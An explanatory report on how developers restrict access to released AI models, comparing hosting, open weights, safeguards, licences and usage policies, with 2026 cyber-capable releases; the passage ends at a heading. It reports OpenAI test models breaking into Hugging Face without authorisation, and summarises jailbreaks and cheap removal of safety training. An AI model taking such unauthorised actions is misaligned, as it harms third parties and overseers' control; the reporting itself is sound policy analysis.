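# Restricting access to released AI models, and explaining the limits of the restrictions

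## What it means to restrict a released model

A restriction, or gate, is any measure that limits who can use an AI model or what they can use it for. Developers restrict their models because one model has many uses, some of them harmful. A language model that corrects a student's grammar can also write phishing emails. Besides deciding whether to publish a model, the developer therefore decides whether people may keep a copy, which requests the model will answer, and whether some customers get more access than others. How long the developer keeps control over these decisions depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on.

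### Hosted models and downloaded copies

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model or alter it by training it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights people outside the company can download, with or without conditions. A hosted model stays on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. People use it through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers.

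A developer can change or withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall a downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the host of a model can still do after release: monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, improve the protections, or shut the model down. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Anthropic used the most drastic of these powers in June 2026, when it suspended access to its model Claude Fable 5. It later restored access. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the company could have stopped new downloads, but every existing copy would have kept working.

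Hosting does not completely restrict access to a model. Users share passwords and screens. Competitors can also collect a model's answers and train their own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic reports that it has caught large-scale attempts to do this to its Claude models. Hosting also has drawbacks for honest users, because the model they depend on can change without notice and their private material passes through someone else's computers.

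### From fully closed to fully open

People often argue about open and closed models as if there were only two settings. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen began this way.
- Gradual or staged: the developer lets the system out in steps and studies the effects between them, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2.
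- Hosted access: people type something into a web page or app and get a result back, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- Cloud or API access: outside programmers can build products on the model, and sometimes train it further, while the developer tracks the activity. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 on these terms.
- Downloadable: people can get the weights but perhaps not the training data or other parts. Meta's OPT-175B is an example.
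- Fully open: weights, code, training data and documentation are all public, as with BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built together.

More open releases make it easier for outsiders to inspect and study a system, but harder for the developer to control the risks. Solaiman sees a serious drawback in more closed releases, because a few rich companies decide by themselves what the technology does and for whom.

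Staged release is an odd fit in the scheme because it is a way of moving along the range. GPT-2 started out mostly closed and ended up as a download. Stability AI planned a similar path in 2022 for its image generator Stable Diffusion, with hosted access first and the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A developer can also gate some of these options by giving access only to approved people, and can withdraw that approval if the model is hosted. For downloads, Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because an approved researcher can send the files to a colleague, though the gate is still an obstacle.

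*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the best-known case for the middle of the range. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model and lets users interact with it in controlled ways. The controls should prevent harmful use and stop users from getting around them by modifying or rebuilding the model. Shevlane compares the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

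An AI model is both a file and a tool. With many kinds of information, one can share some facts and withhold others, but this does not work with instructions for making something, because no amount of knowledge lets the recipient do only the good things. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text without replacing that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model. Hosting a model avoids this problem because people can use the tool without getting the file. It also lets the developer distinguish more finely between uses. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, forbade others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case,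 such as writing social media posts. It could also watch for breaches and change the rules later.

Critics object that restricting access leaves power with the companies. Shevlane answers that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access instead of companies. This answer is sound, but it depends on someone creating those bodies and giving them authority, and until that happens the company that sells the model also decides who gets access to it.

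Someone who is permitted to use a model may still be unable to use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that access also depends on resources, ease of use, and how well the model serves a particular person's purposes, for instance in their language. By their figures, in early 2025 a user who wanted to run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally needed at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before buying servers, and about $300,000 to run it at its original precision. The processors needed for DeepSeek v3, another open-weight model, cost $256,000. Meanwhile, anyone with a web browser could try leading models whose weights were secret. A "closed" model may therefore reach more people than an "open" one, including people with bad intentions and few technical skills.

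The price of hardware is a poor safety measure because users can rent processors or pay another company to host an open-weight model. Small models that DeepSeek distilled from its larger reasoning model could run on a personal computer. A $200,000 hardware bill is also more likely to stop a university research group than a well-funded criminal one. The developer does not set this barrier and cannot restore it once it falls.

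### Five kinds of restriction

Developers mostly want to restrict uses in which the model would let people do much more than they could with tools already available. Many developers call this capability gain uplift. A model provides almost no uplift by repeating a published description of an old software flaw, since an attacker could find the same page with a search engine. It provides much more if it discovers an unknown flaw and writes the code to exploit it, because a beginner could not get that from a search. Unfortunately, this skill is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The people who maintain a web browser need to find its flaws to repair them, but a thief can use the same skill to break in.

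A safeguard is a technical measure that makes a model, or the system around it, refuse, block or detect harmful use. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a request for help breaking into a computer set off its classifiers, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is called a fallback.

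Safeguards fail in two ways. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, such as a student's homework question about how viruses reproduce. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a model might refuse to write a letter for a swindler, then write it when the swindler rewords the request. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks. Developers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, or testing safeguards by trying to defeat them. They report the results in a system card, the document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards at release.

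Technical safeguards are only one way to restrict a released model. A usage policy is the developer's list of forbidden uses, which binds the user through a contract or licence. A behavioural-use licence similarly lets people copy and change an open-weight model but forbids certain named uses. With the other common measures, there are five kinds of restriction.

| Restriction | What it acts on | Can the developer take access back? | Who enforces it |
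|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and usage policy | The uses that a person agrees to avoid | Only on a hosted model; a downloaded copy goes on working whatever the terms | The developer, through contract and the courts, and on a hosted model by closing accounts |
| Approval before download | Who receives the weights | No, once the download is complete | The developer or the website that distributes the weights, at the moment of download only |
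| Account controls | Who uses a hosted model, from where and how much | Yes, at any time | The company that hosts the model |
| Request blocking | Individual requests and answers | Yes on a hosted model; on a downloaded copy the user can remove the safeguard | The host's classifiers and the model's own refusals |
| Vetted access | Which people or organisations get a model with fewer restrictions (a trusted-access programme) | Yes, as long as the model stays hosted | The developer, sometimes in consultation with a government |

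Developers usually combine several of these restrictions, and one kind can replace another. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose illnesses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would ruin the model for every other medical purpose, or could vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. Vetting is more precise, but it works only if the developer controls access to the model. Whether the developer has that control is the sharpest difference between the rows of the table. Toh and Jain point to several experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from open-weight models for a few hundred dollars or less, so the licence may be the only restriction left on a downloaded model, and it has no effect until someone discovers a breach and acts on it.

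### From GPT-2 to the releases of 2026

Restricted release became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the trained model for fear of malicious use. It instead published a version with 124 million weights, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and wanted time to study each size before releasing the next. Outside institutions, including Cornell University, examined the model under special agreements. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*,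 described a largely negative reaction from language researchers, who complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and readers in Cornell's survey found the full model's text barely more credible than that of the next size down (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). These findings do not settle whether the caution was wise, because OpenAI mostly watched public forums, where a government or a skilled criminal group would be unlikely to announce its plans, and because a model that nobody misused may never have been very dangerous. The delay also did not give OpenAI lasting control, since students built and published a similar model before the last stage. Shevlane declines to call the episode structured access, because the smaller models were worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks, and OpenAI could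 not control them after publication.

By April 2026 the reason for holding a model back was much more concrete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company offered it only to selected partners, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. In June Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5 for the public, with classifiers and a fallback, and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. OpenAI did something similar in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened the safeguards, because Astra was its first model to reach the cybersecurity capability level it calls Critical. Astra went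 first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. The 2019 restriction had only delayed the release of the weights to everyone, whereas in 2026 the public got a powerful hosted model fairly quickly but without access to particular abilities. Even this degree of public access may not last. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies had far more powerful models in-house, that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal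 doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models had already been responsible for several security incidents, including a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

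## Deciding how much to restrict

A developer has to decide how much restriction a model needs before choosing among licences, account controls and filters. Six questions help, and their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What harm could the model do? "Cyber misuse" is too broad to act on. Breaking into a well-protected hospital network through a flaw that nobody knew about is specific enough for a developer to test whether the model can do it.
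2. Who would do it? A bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service differ in skill, money and patience, and a measure that stops the teenager may not delay the spies by a day. Sometimes the answer is the model itself, acting without anyone's permission, and then limits on customers don't help.
3. What could those people do with the model that they can't do already? The right comparison is with the best tool they can get without restrictions, which now includes some very capable open-weight models. If the answer is "nothing much", a restriction inconveniences honest users and prevents no harm, and the developer can stop here.
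4. Can the developer undo the release? With a hosted model it can start with loose limits and tighten them. With published weights it can't, so it has to settle its doubts beforehand.
5. What legitimate use would the restriction prevent? The people who lose most from a block on hacking are often the ones who repair software.
6. How long will the restriction matter? It stops preventing the harm once people can get an equally capable model elsewhere without it.

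The last two answers are best considered together, because a restriction that greatly hampers defenders may be worthwhile if it gives six months of protection but not if it gives three weeks.

### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published much of its reasoning about Astra as it went along, so readers can check it against these questions. The company judges dangerous abilities by its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity, without human help. It also counts as Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the level below, called High.

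On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements. By September 1 it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the test material had contaminated the training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a single browser component that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating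 system.

OpenAI said harm could come from malicious customers or from the model taking unauthorised actions. The second risk explains part of the delay. In July, OpenAI models being tested broke into Hugging Face. The company then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra was not involved in the break-in. It kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, restarting the main one on August 28.

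Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got Astra first, on September 3, according to Axios. A day later, Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model was already reaching Business customers and Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, expected it to reach the API and other paying users within the week. Defenders can't repair much software in a day, so this first stage can't have helped them much. The important restriction was on advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI planned to open to vetted defenders after its first testers.

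On the third question, what the model adds, OpenAI's published comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI compared Astra with its own GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker who can't use Astra will choose the best model available without restrictions. In September that was probably GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The research group Epoch AI scores models on an index of cybersecurity ability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give October scores of 171 for Astra and 160 for GLM-5.3. That 11-point lead is larger than the 8-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April (165), though Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

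OpenAI addressed the fifth question frankly, saying it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company also acknowledged that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. It promised to widen access over time but gave no date, which leaves the sixth question unanswered.

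### How much time a restriction buys

For cybersecurity one can put a rough number on that question. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that in October the best open-weight model scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Suppose a developer launches a model under restrictions today and defenders get access after one month. If attackers have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, the defenders' lead is the gap minus their own delay:

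- 6 months − 1 month = 5 months
- 7 months − 1 month = 6 months

Five to six months is a useful amount of time to find and repair flaws. But the result assumes that the next open-weight model arrives as far behind as the last one did, that attackers have no earlier way in, that Epoch's index measures the skills attackers need, and that defenders use their access to repair flaws.

The starting figure is also too high, because Lee and Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already available. Z.ai launched it in mid-August and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners. Attackers could therefore download it from around the end of August. On the index, GLM-5.3 falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out in March and April, so attackers waited roughly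 four to six months for it. Subtracting the defenders' month reduces the lead to between three and five months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows how much the measured lag between closed and open-weight models can depend on the date chosen. When the weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days before. By December 3 the same calculation gave 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Anyone planning a restricted launch should use the lag on the day the open weights are released, since attackers can use the open model from then on.

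Raschka measured general ability, where open-weight models trail closed ones by less than they do in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On short tasks, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulations than short tasks, and the simulations lack the active defenders a real attacker would face. Its newer tests, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the gap has broadly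 held. Mythos 5 dates from June, and an equally capable model was available for download in November.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap | Lead if defenders wait a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity index, counted back from October 2026 | 6–7 months | 5–6 months |
| The same index, counted to the release of GLM-5.3's weights | GLM-5.3 against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | about 4–6 months | about 3–5 months |
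| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months | 3–6 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5 in simulated attacks | about 5 months | about 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, on the day of release | about 2 months | about 1 month |

Several things could shorten the lead further. It would end early against anyone who jailbroke the hosted model or stole its weights, and slow vetting would also shorten it. The lead also varies by skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, and trailed them only at exploiting flaws. Defenders may therefore have had hardly any lead in finding flaws.

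The biggest deduction probably comes from the repairs. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the defenders to whom Anthropic gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a similar open-weight model arrived about five months later. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the repair reaches their computer, and attackers can use a published repair to locate the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that its makers had published but not yet delivered to users. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A five-month lead therefore has to cover discovery, repair and delivery, and the developer has little control over delivery.

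### The case for restricting

The main argument for caution is that a developer can relax a strict limit later but can't recall published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes this argument and adds that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not show that open-weight models are safe. It argues that developers should release weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. It concedes that the industry has no common way of applying this standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

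Safeguards on published models have also done badly in tests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing models and doesn't publish their weights, but people with less at stake have found much the same. AISI met few refusals when it tested open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

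Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes in favour of open models, argued in early autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument, but admits that he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, turbulent period of repair. He still expects familiar kinds of trouble to arrive faster, but no sudden collapse.

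His evidence can't show what an April leak would have done. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent months using Mythos to repair software. If little happened in September, that may be because the restriction had worked. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, because the count includes flaws that defenders found and reported as well as attacks.

### The case against

Restricting access keeps out people who would have found problems. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, requires the model's weights, and outsiders who can only send requests to a hosted model have to trust much of what the developer says about it. A developer can reduce this loss of scrutiny by giving selected researchers deeper access, but the developer then chooses who inspects its model.

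A second objection is that restrictions leave power over advanced defensive tools with a few closed-model companies. Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that open-source programmers and small security teams should have such tools too, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Z.ai has a commercial interest in the argument, but a volunteer who maintains widely used software is less likely to pass vetting than a large bank, and many banks depend on the volunteer's code. Z.ai compromised by giving selected partners access first and letting everyone download the model two weeks later. The partners' lead of at most two weeks was short by the standard of any row in the table, but the delay did little harm to everyone else.

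Access is even more unequal between countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. A government without such equipment can't train a leading model, but it can download a smaller one, adapt it to local languages and keep its citizens' data in the country. If it has to rent a hosted model instead, a foreign company can change the terms or cut off access, as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 showed.

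Finally, users who find a hosted model too restrictive or too expensive can switch to an open-weight one. The open-weight models that AISI tested were much cheaper and had weaker safeguards. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Many customers would switch for the lower price alone, so a developer that loosened its safeguards wouldn't win them all back.

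The argument that restricting any single model is pointless works against a restriction meant to last for years, but much less well against one meant to last until autumn. Uren (2026) made this argument in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, saying that the capabilities had already spread too far to contain. That was premature. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

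### Can restriction make people less safe?

Gomes goes further than most critics, arguing that restricting access "may displace risks rather than reduce them" if people have no supervised alternative. They would turn to smuggled hardware, foreign providers and models on private computers, where nobody is watching. If he is right, a developer's restrictions could increase the danger.

His evidence shows that people evade restrictions and that computing power is unequal between countries, but the claim needs a comparison of the harm done with and without a restriction. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That case concerns hardware rather than access to models, and the smugglers' trouble and expense suggest that the controls hindered them. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected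 or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools against company rules. But public tools are often hosted, so many of these employees may still have been using a model whose developer could monitor them.

Gomes also points out that safety training can be removed from closed models, a weakness usually associated with open ones. Researchers did this to a hosted OpenAI model for less than $0.20, using the fine-tuning service that the company sold to customers. Keeping the weights private therefore isn't enough to protect the safety training, but a model's host can at least screen the use of that service or withdraw it.

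The claim does hold under narrower conditions. Consider a criminal whom Astra refused in September 2026. He could download GLM-5.3, and OpenAI would lose its chance to notice him and close his account, but he would be working with a weaker model. While the open-weight alternative is clearly worse, the restriction reduces both what OpenAI can see and what the criminal can do, which is probably a good trade. Once he can download an equal model, he loses little by leaving, apart from the trouble and expense of running it. Defenders who obey the rules, or who can't run a large model themselves, still face the restriction. From then on, the restriction may well do more harm than good.

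This gives a developer a practical reason, when it imposes a restriction, to schedule a review for about the time it expects open-weight models to catch up. It also supports the condition in Gomes's argument, because a vetted defender with fuller access to the hosted model has no need to leave. His own solution is to build controls into the chips so that the hardware could verify what people run on it. He recognises that the chips already in use would be a problem for years, and a developer deciding about a release this month can't rely on his solution.

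### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

The most restrictive choice is not to release a model at all. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but had no plans to release. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains in its normal research. By November, the debate that Mills reported had widened to all future frontier models, and some people wanted to stop training new ones. One idea was for companies to keep the models to themselves and offer the models' abilities to outsiders through products for business, science and mathematics.

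Keeping a model in-house prevents malicious customers from misusing it, but doesn't prevent harm that the model causes by itself. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The break-in at Hugging Face is the obvious example of a model causing harm by itself. The models had no outside customers, and they had fewer protections than a public model would have had because OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards as part of the test. OpenAI later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the incident.

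Limiting a model to internal use also wastes the time that a restriction is supposed to give defenders. Other developers keep working whether or not a company releases its best model. If outside defenders get access one month after the model is ready, they may have several months to prepare before someone else publishes the weights of a model with similar abilities. Without access, they first encounter those abilities when the weights are published. A company that withholds a model because it could harm other people's software can still let some of those people use it, under supervision, to look for the flaws.

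## Licences and usage policies

A developer that decides to release a model usually begins by writing down what people may not do with it. These terms are easy to write, but whether the developer can enforce them depends on who has agreed to them and what rights the developer has in the model.

### How the terms bind people

The usage policy for a hosted model is part of a contract, in which the customer accepts the developer's terms of service in exchange for access to the model. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, explain that most American courts hold visitors to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice. Developers can easily meet this test, and they rarely need a court anyway, because they can close the account of a customer who breaks the contract.

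Downloaded weights usually come with a licence, which is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise prevent. Copyright normally prevents people from copying or altering someone else's work, and a licence lets them do so on certain conditions. A person who breaks a condition is copying without permission, so the owner can sue for infringement, as software developers regularly do. American law treats some licence terms as conditions of the permission, but others as separate promises, which the owner can enforce only under contract law.

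A developer can form a contract with users by making them click to accept the terms before they download a model, as Meta does on its official Llama pages. But people upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of those copies may not have agreed to anything. A list of unsuitable uses in a model card, the page that describes a model, doesn't bind anyone unless the licence or terms of service refer to it.

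### Four licences compared

Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence from 2004, is the most common licence on popular open-weight models. OpenRAIL is a family of behavioural-use licences written for AI, and it covers BLOOM and some versions of Stable Diffusion. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama. The Chinese company Alibaba mostly releases its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but also publishes a usage policy. Qwen accounted for 19% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

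| | Apache 2.0 | OpenRAIL | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None | Varies; BLOOM's version includes breaking the law, spreading verifiable falsehoods and predicting whether someone will commit a crime | Includes illegal activity, violence, harassment, deception and weapons work | None in the licence; the separate policy covers illegal, deceptive and high-risk uses, among others |
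| User-number threshold | None | None | Above 700 million monthly users, a company needs further permission from Meta | None in Apache 2.0; the older Qwen-VL licence restricted companies with over 100 million users |
| Regional exclusion | None | None | Llama 4's terms exclude people and companies based in the European Union | None in the licence |
| Duty to pass terms on | Include the licence, keep existing notices and mark any changes | Include the use restrictions with every copy and altered version | Include the use restrictions; since Llama 3.1, also start the name of a derived model with "Llama" | As for Apache 2.0, so the policy need not travel with the model |
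| Response to a forbidden use | None | The developer may restrict use | The licence ends | Warnings, removal and similar measures |

Not all of these terms are about safety. The Llama licence allows most commercial use, and *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) classes it as commercially permissive, but Meta's largest rivals exceed the user threshold and must ask for permission. Llama 2's licence also forbade using the model's outputs to improve other large language models, a ban Meta dropped with Llama 3.1. The regional exclusion covers models that handle images as well as text, but Europeans may still use products that others build on them.

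Qwen's usage policy has the weakest legal basis. Apache 2.0 gives everyone an irrevocable right to use the work and sets conditions for redistributing it. A usage policy on a separate web page probably can't take that right back. Chae and colleagues found that Qwen's model cards don't mention the policy, so a careful reader could check both the card and the licence without learning that Alibaba objects to a particular use. Some Chinese developers put the restrictions in the licence itself. For example, DeepSeek's own licence agreement, which covers some of its models, forbids military use.

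### What developers forbid

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024. Twelve of the developers published the weights of their main model. He went through each policy line by line and sorted the forbidden uses into 127 categories. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, listed six.

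False information and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, and harm to children in 21. Only nine policies mentioned political content, eight medical advice and seven weapons. These counts measure how specific the policies are, not how strict. Klyman marked a category only when a policy used nearly identical wording, and all 30 policies also forbade unlawful content in general, so a policy that never mentions child abuse images still forbids them.

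Developers of open-weight models banned slightly more uses on average than developers of closed models (24.5 against 20), although they have much less power to enforce the bans. Klyman suggests that this lack of power may be part of the reason, since a ban commits a developer to little if the developer can't enforce it. Many developers of open-weight models also reuse standard licences with long lists of banned uses, and his average leaves out those with no policy.

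Differences between developers' usage policies complicate enforcement for cloud companies that host models from several developers. Amazon's cloud service offered models from Anthropic and six other developers in the study, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the categories. The host would have to enforce several policies or apply the strictest rule to everyone, and Klyman found little evidence that hosts had built the tools to do either.

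Broad wording also restricts people the developer probably did not mean to restrict. Llama 2's policy forbade operating "heavy machinery" in ways that risk injury, without defining the term. A robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly breach this rule. Bans on content about illegal drugs can restrict a charity that gives drug users safety advice.

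Behavioural-use licences spread quickly after 2022, mostly as Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), which include OpenRAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) reports that RAILs grew from 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 (209 models) to 24% in January 2024 (41,700 of 174,163). Image generators were the most common type of model under a RAIL, largely because Stable Diffusion used one and anyone who published an altered version had to keep its restrictions. The 41,700 models therefore don't represent 41,700 separate decisions to choose a RAIL over other licences. By downloads, RAILs ranked fourth, behind the permissive Apache and MIT licences and Creative Commons.

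McDuff and colleagues also sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they differed on medical and military uses. One of the four developers interviewed said licensing was "not our expertise". McDuff and colleagues recommend a standard core of clauses that developers can adapt, for example for a medical model.

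Most popular models still have permissive licences. Of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined in January 2026, 61.4% had one and only 21.2% came with a usage policy. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% had some safety information, though that figure is generous because the keywords used to identify it included forms of "environment" and "interact". Chae and colleagues argue that a model card can inform people but can't forbid anything. They want the card to describe the risks, a usage policy to list the forbidden uses, and the licence to make that policy binding.

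### How terms disappear downstream

A use restriction can only influence people who know about it. To see how often restrictions reach people, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into the software that uses them. They searched code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, for the names of 9,112 models. After they excluded code that only mentioned a model without running it, 136,375 projects using 6,999 models remained. They then compared each project's licences with those of the models it used.

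By their rules, 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model's licence and a project's licence were violations. In 85% of these violations, the model had a licence written for AI, often with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI licences led to a project licence of the same kind. For example, a programmer might build a homework app on Llama and publish the code under the MIT licence. The next programmer to copy the app would see permission to do almost anything, and no mention of the uses Meta forbids.

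The 35.5% depends heavily on the rules for counting a violation. Under two existing tables of compatible licences, the rates were 1.1% and 3.2%. Those tables are probably too lenient, because they largely ignore the terms specific to AI licences. But the stricter rules behind the 35.5% may count too many violations. Many of these projects probably contain only code that fetches the model from Hugging Face by name, so the weights stay there under their original licence and the MIT licence covers only the programmer's own work. The study measured how often a warning disappears, but has no data on how often anyone used a model for something forbidden. Jewitt and colleagues found that a different choice of licence would fix 86.4% of the violations, which suggests that people were careless more than defiant.

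The evidence from altered models is harder to explain away, because people who publish altered models are usually redistributing weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) tracks licences from parent models to their descendants on Hugging Face. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses of its Gemma models. Descendants that drop this licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't restrict how a model is used.

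### Does the developer own the weights?

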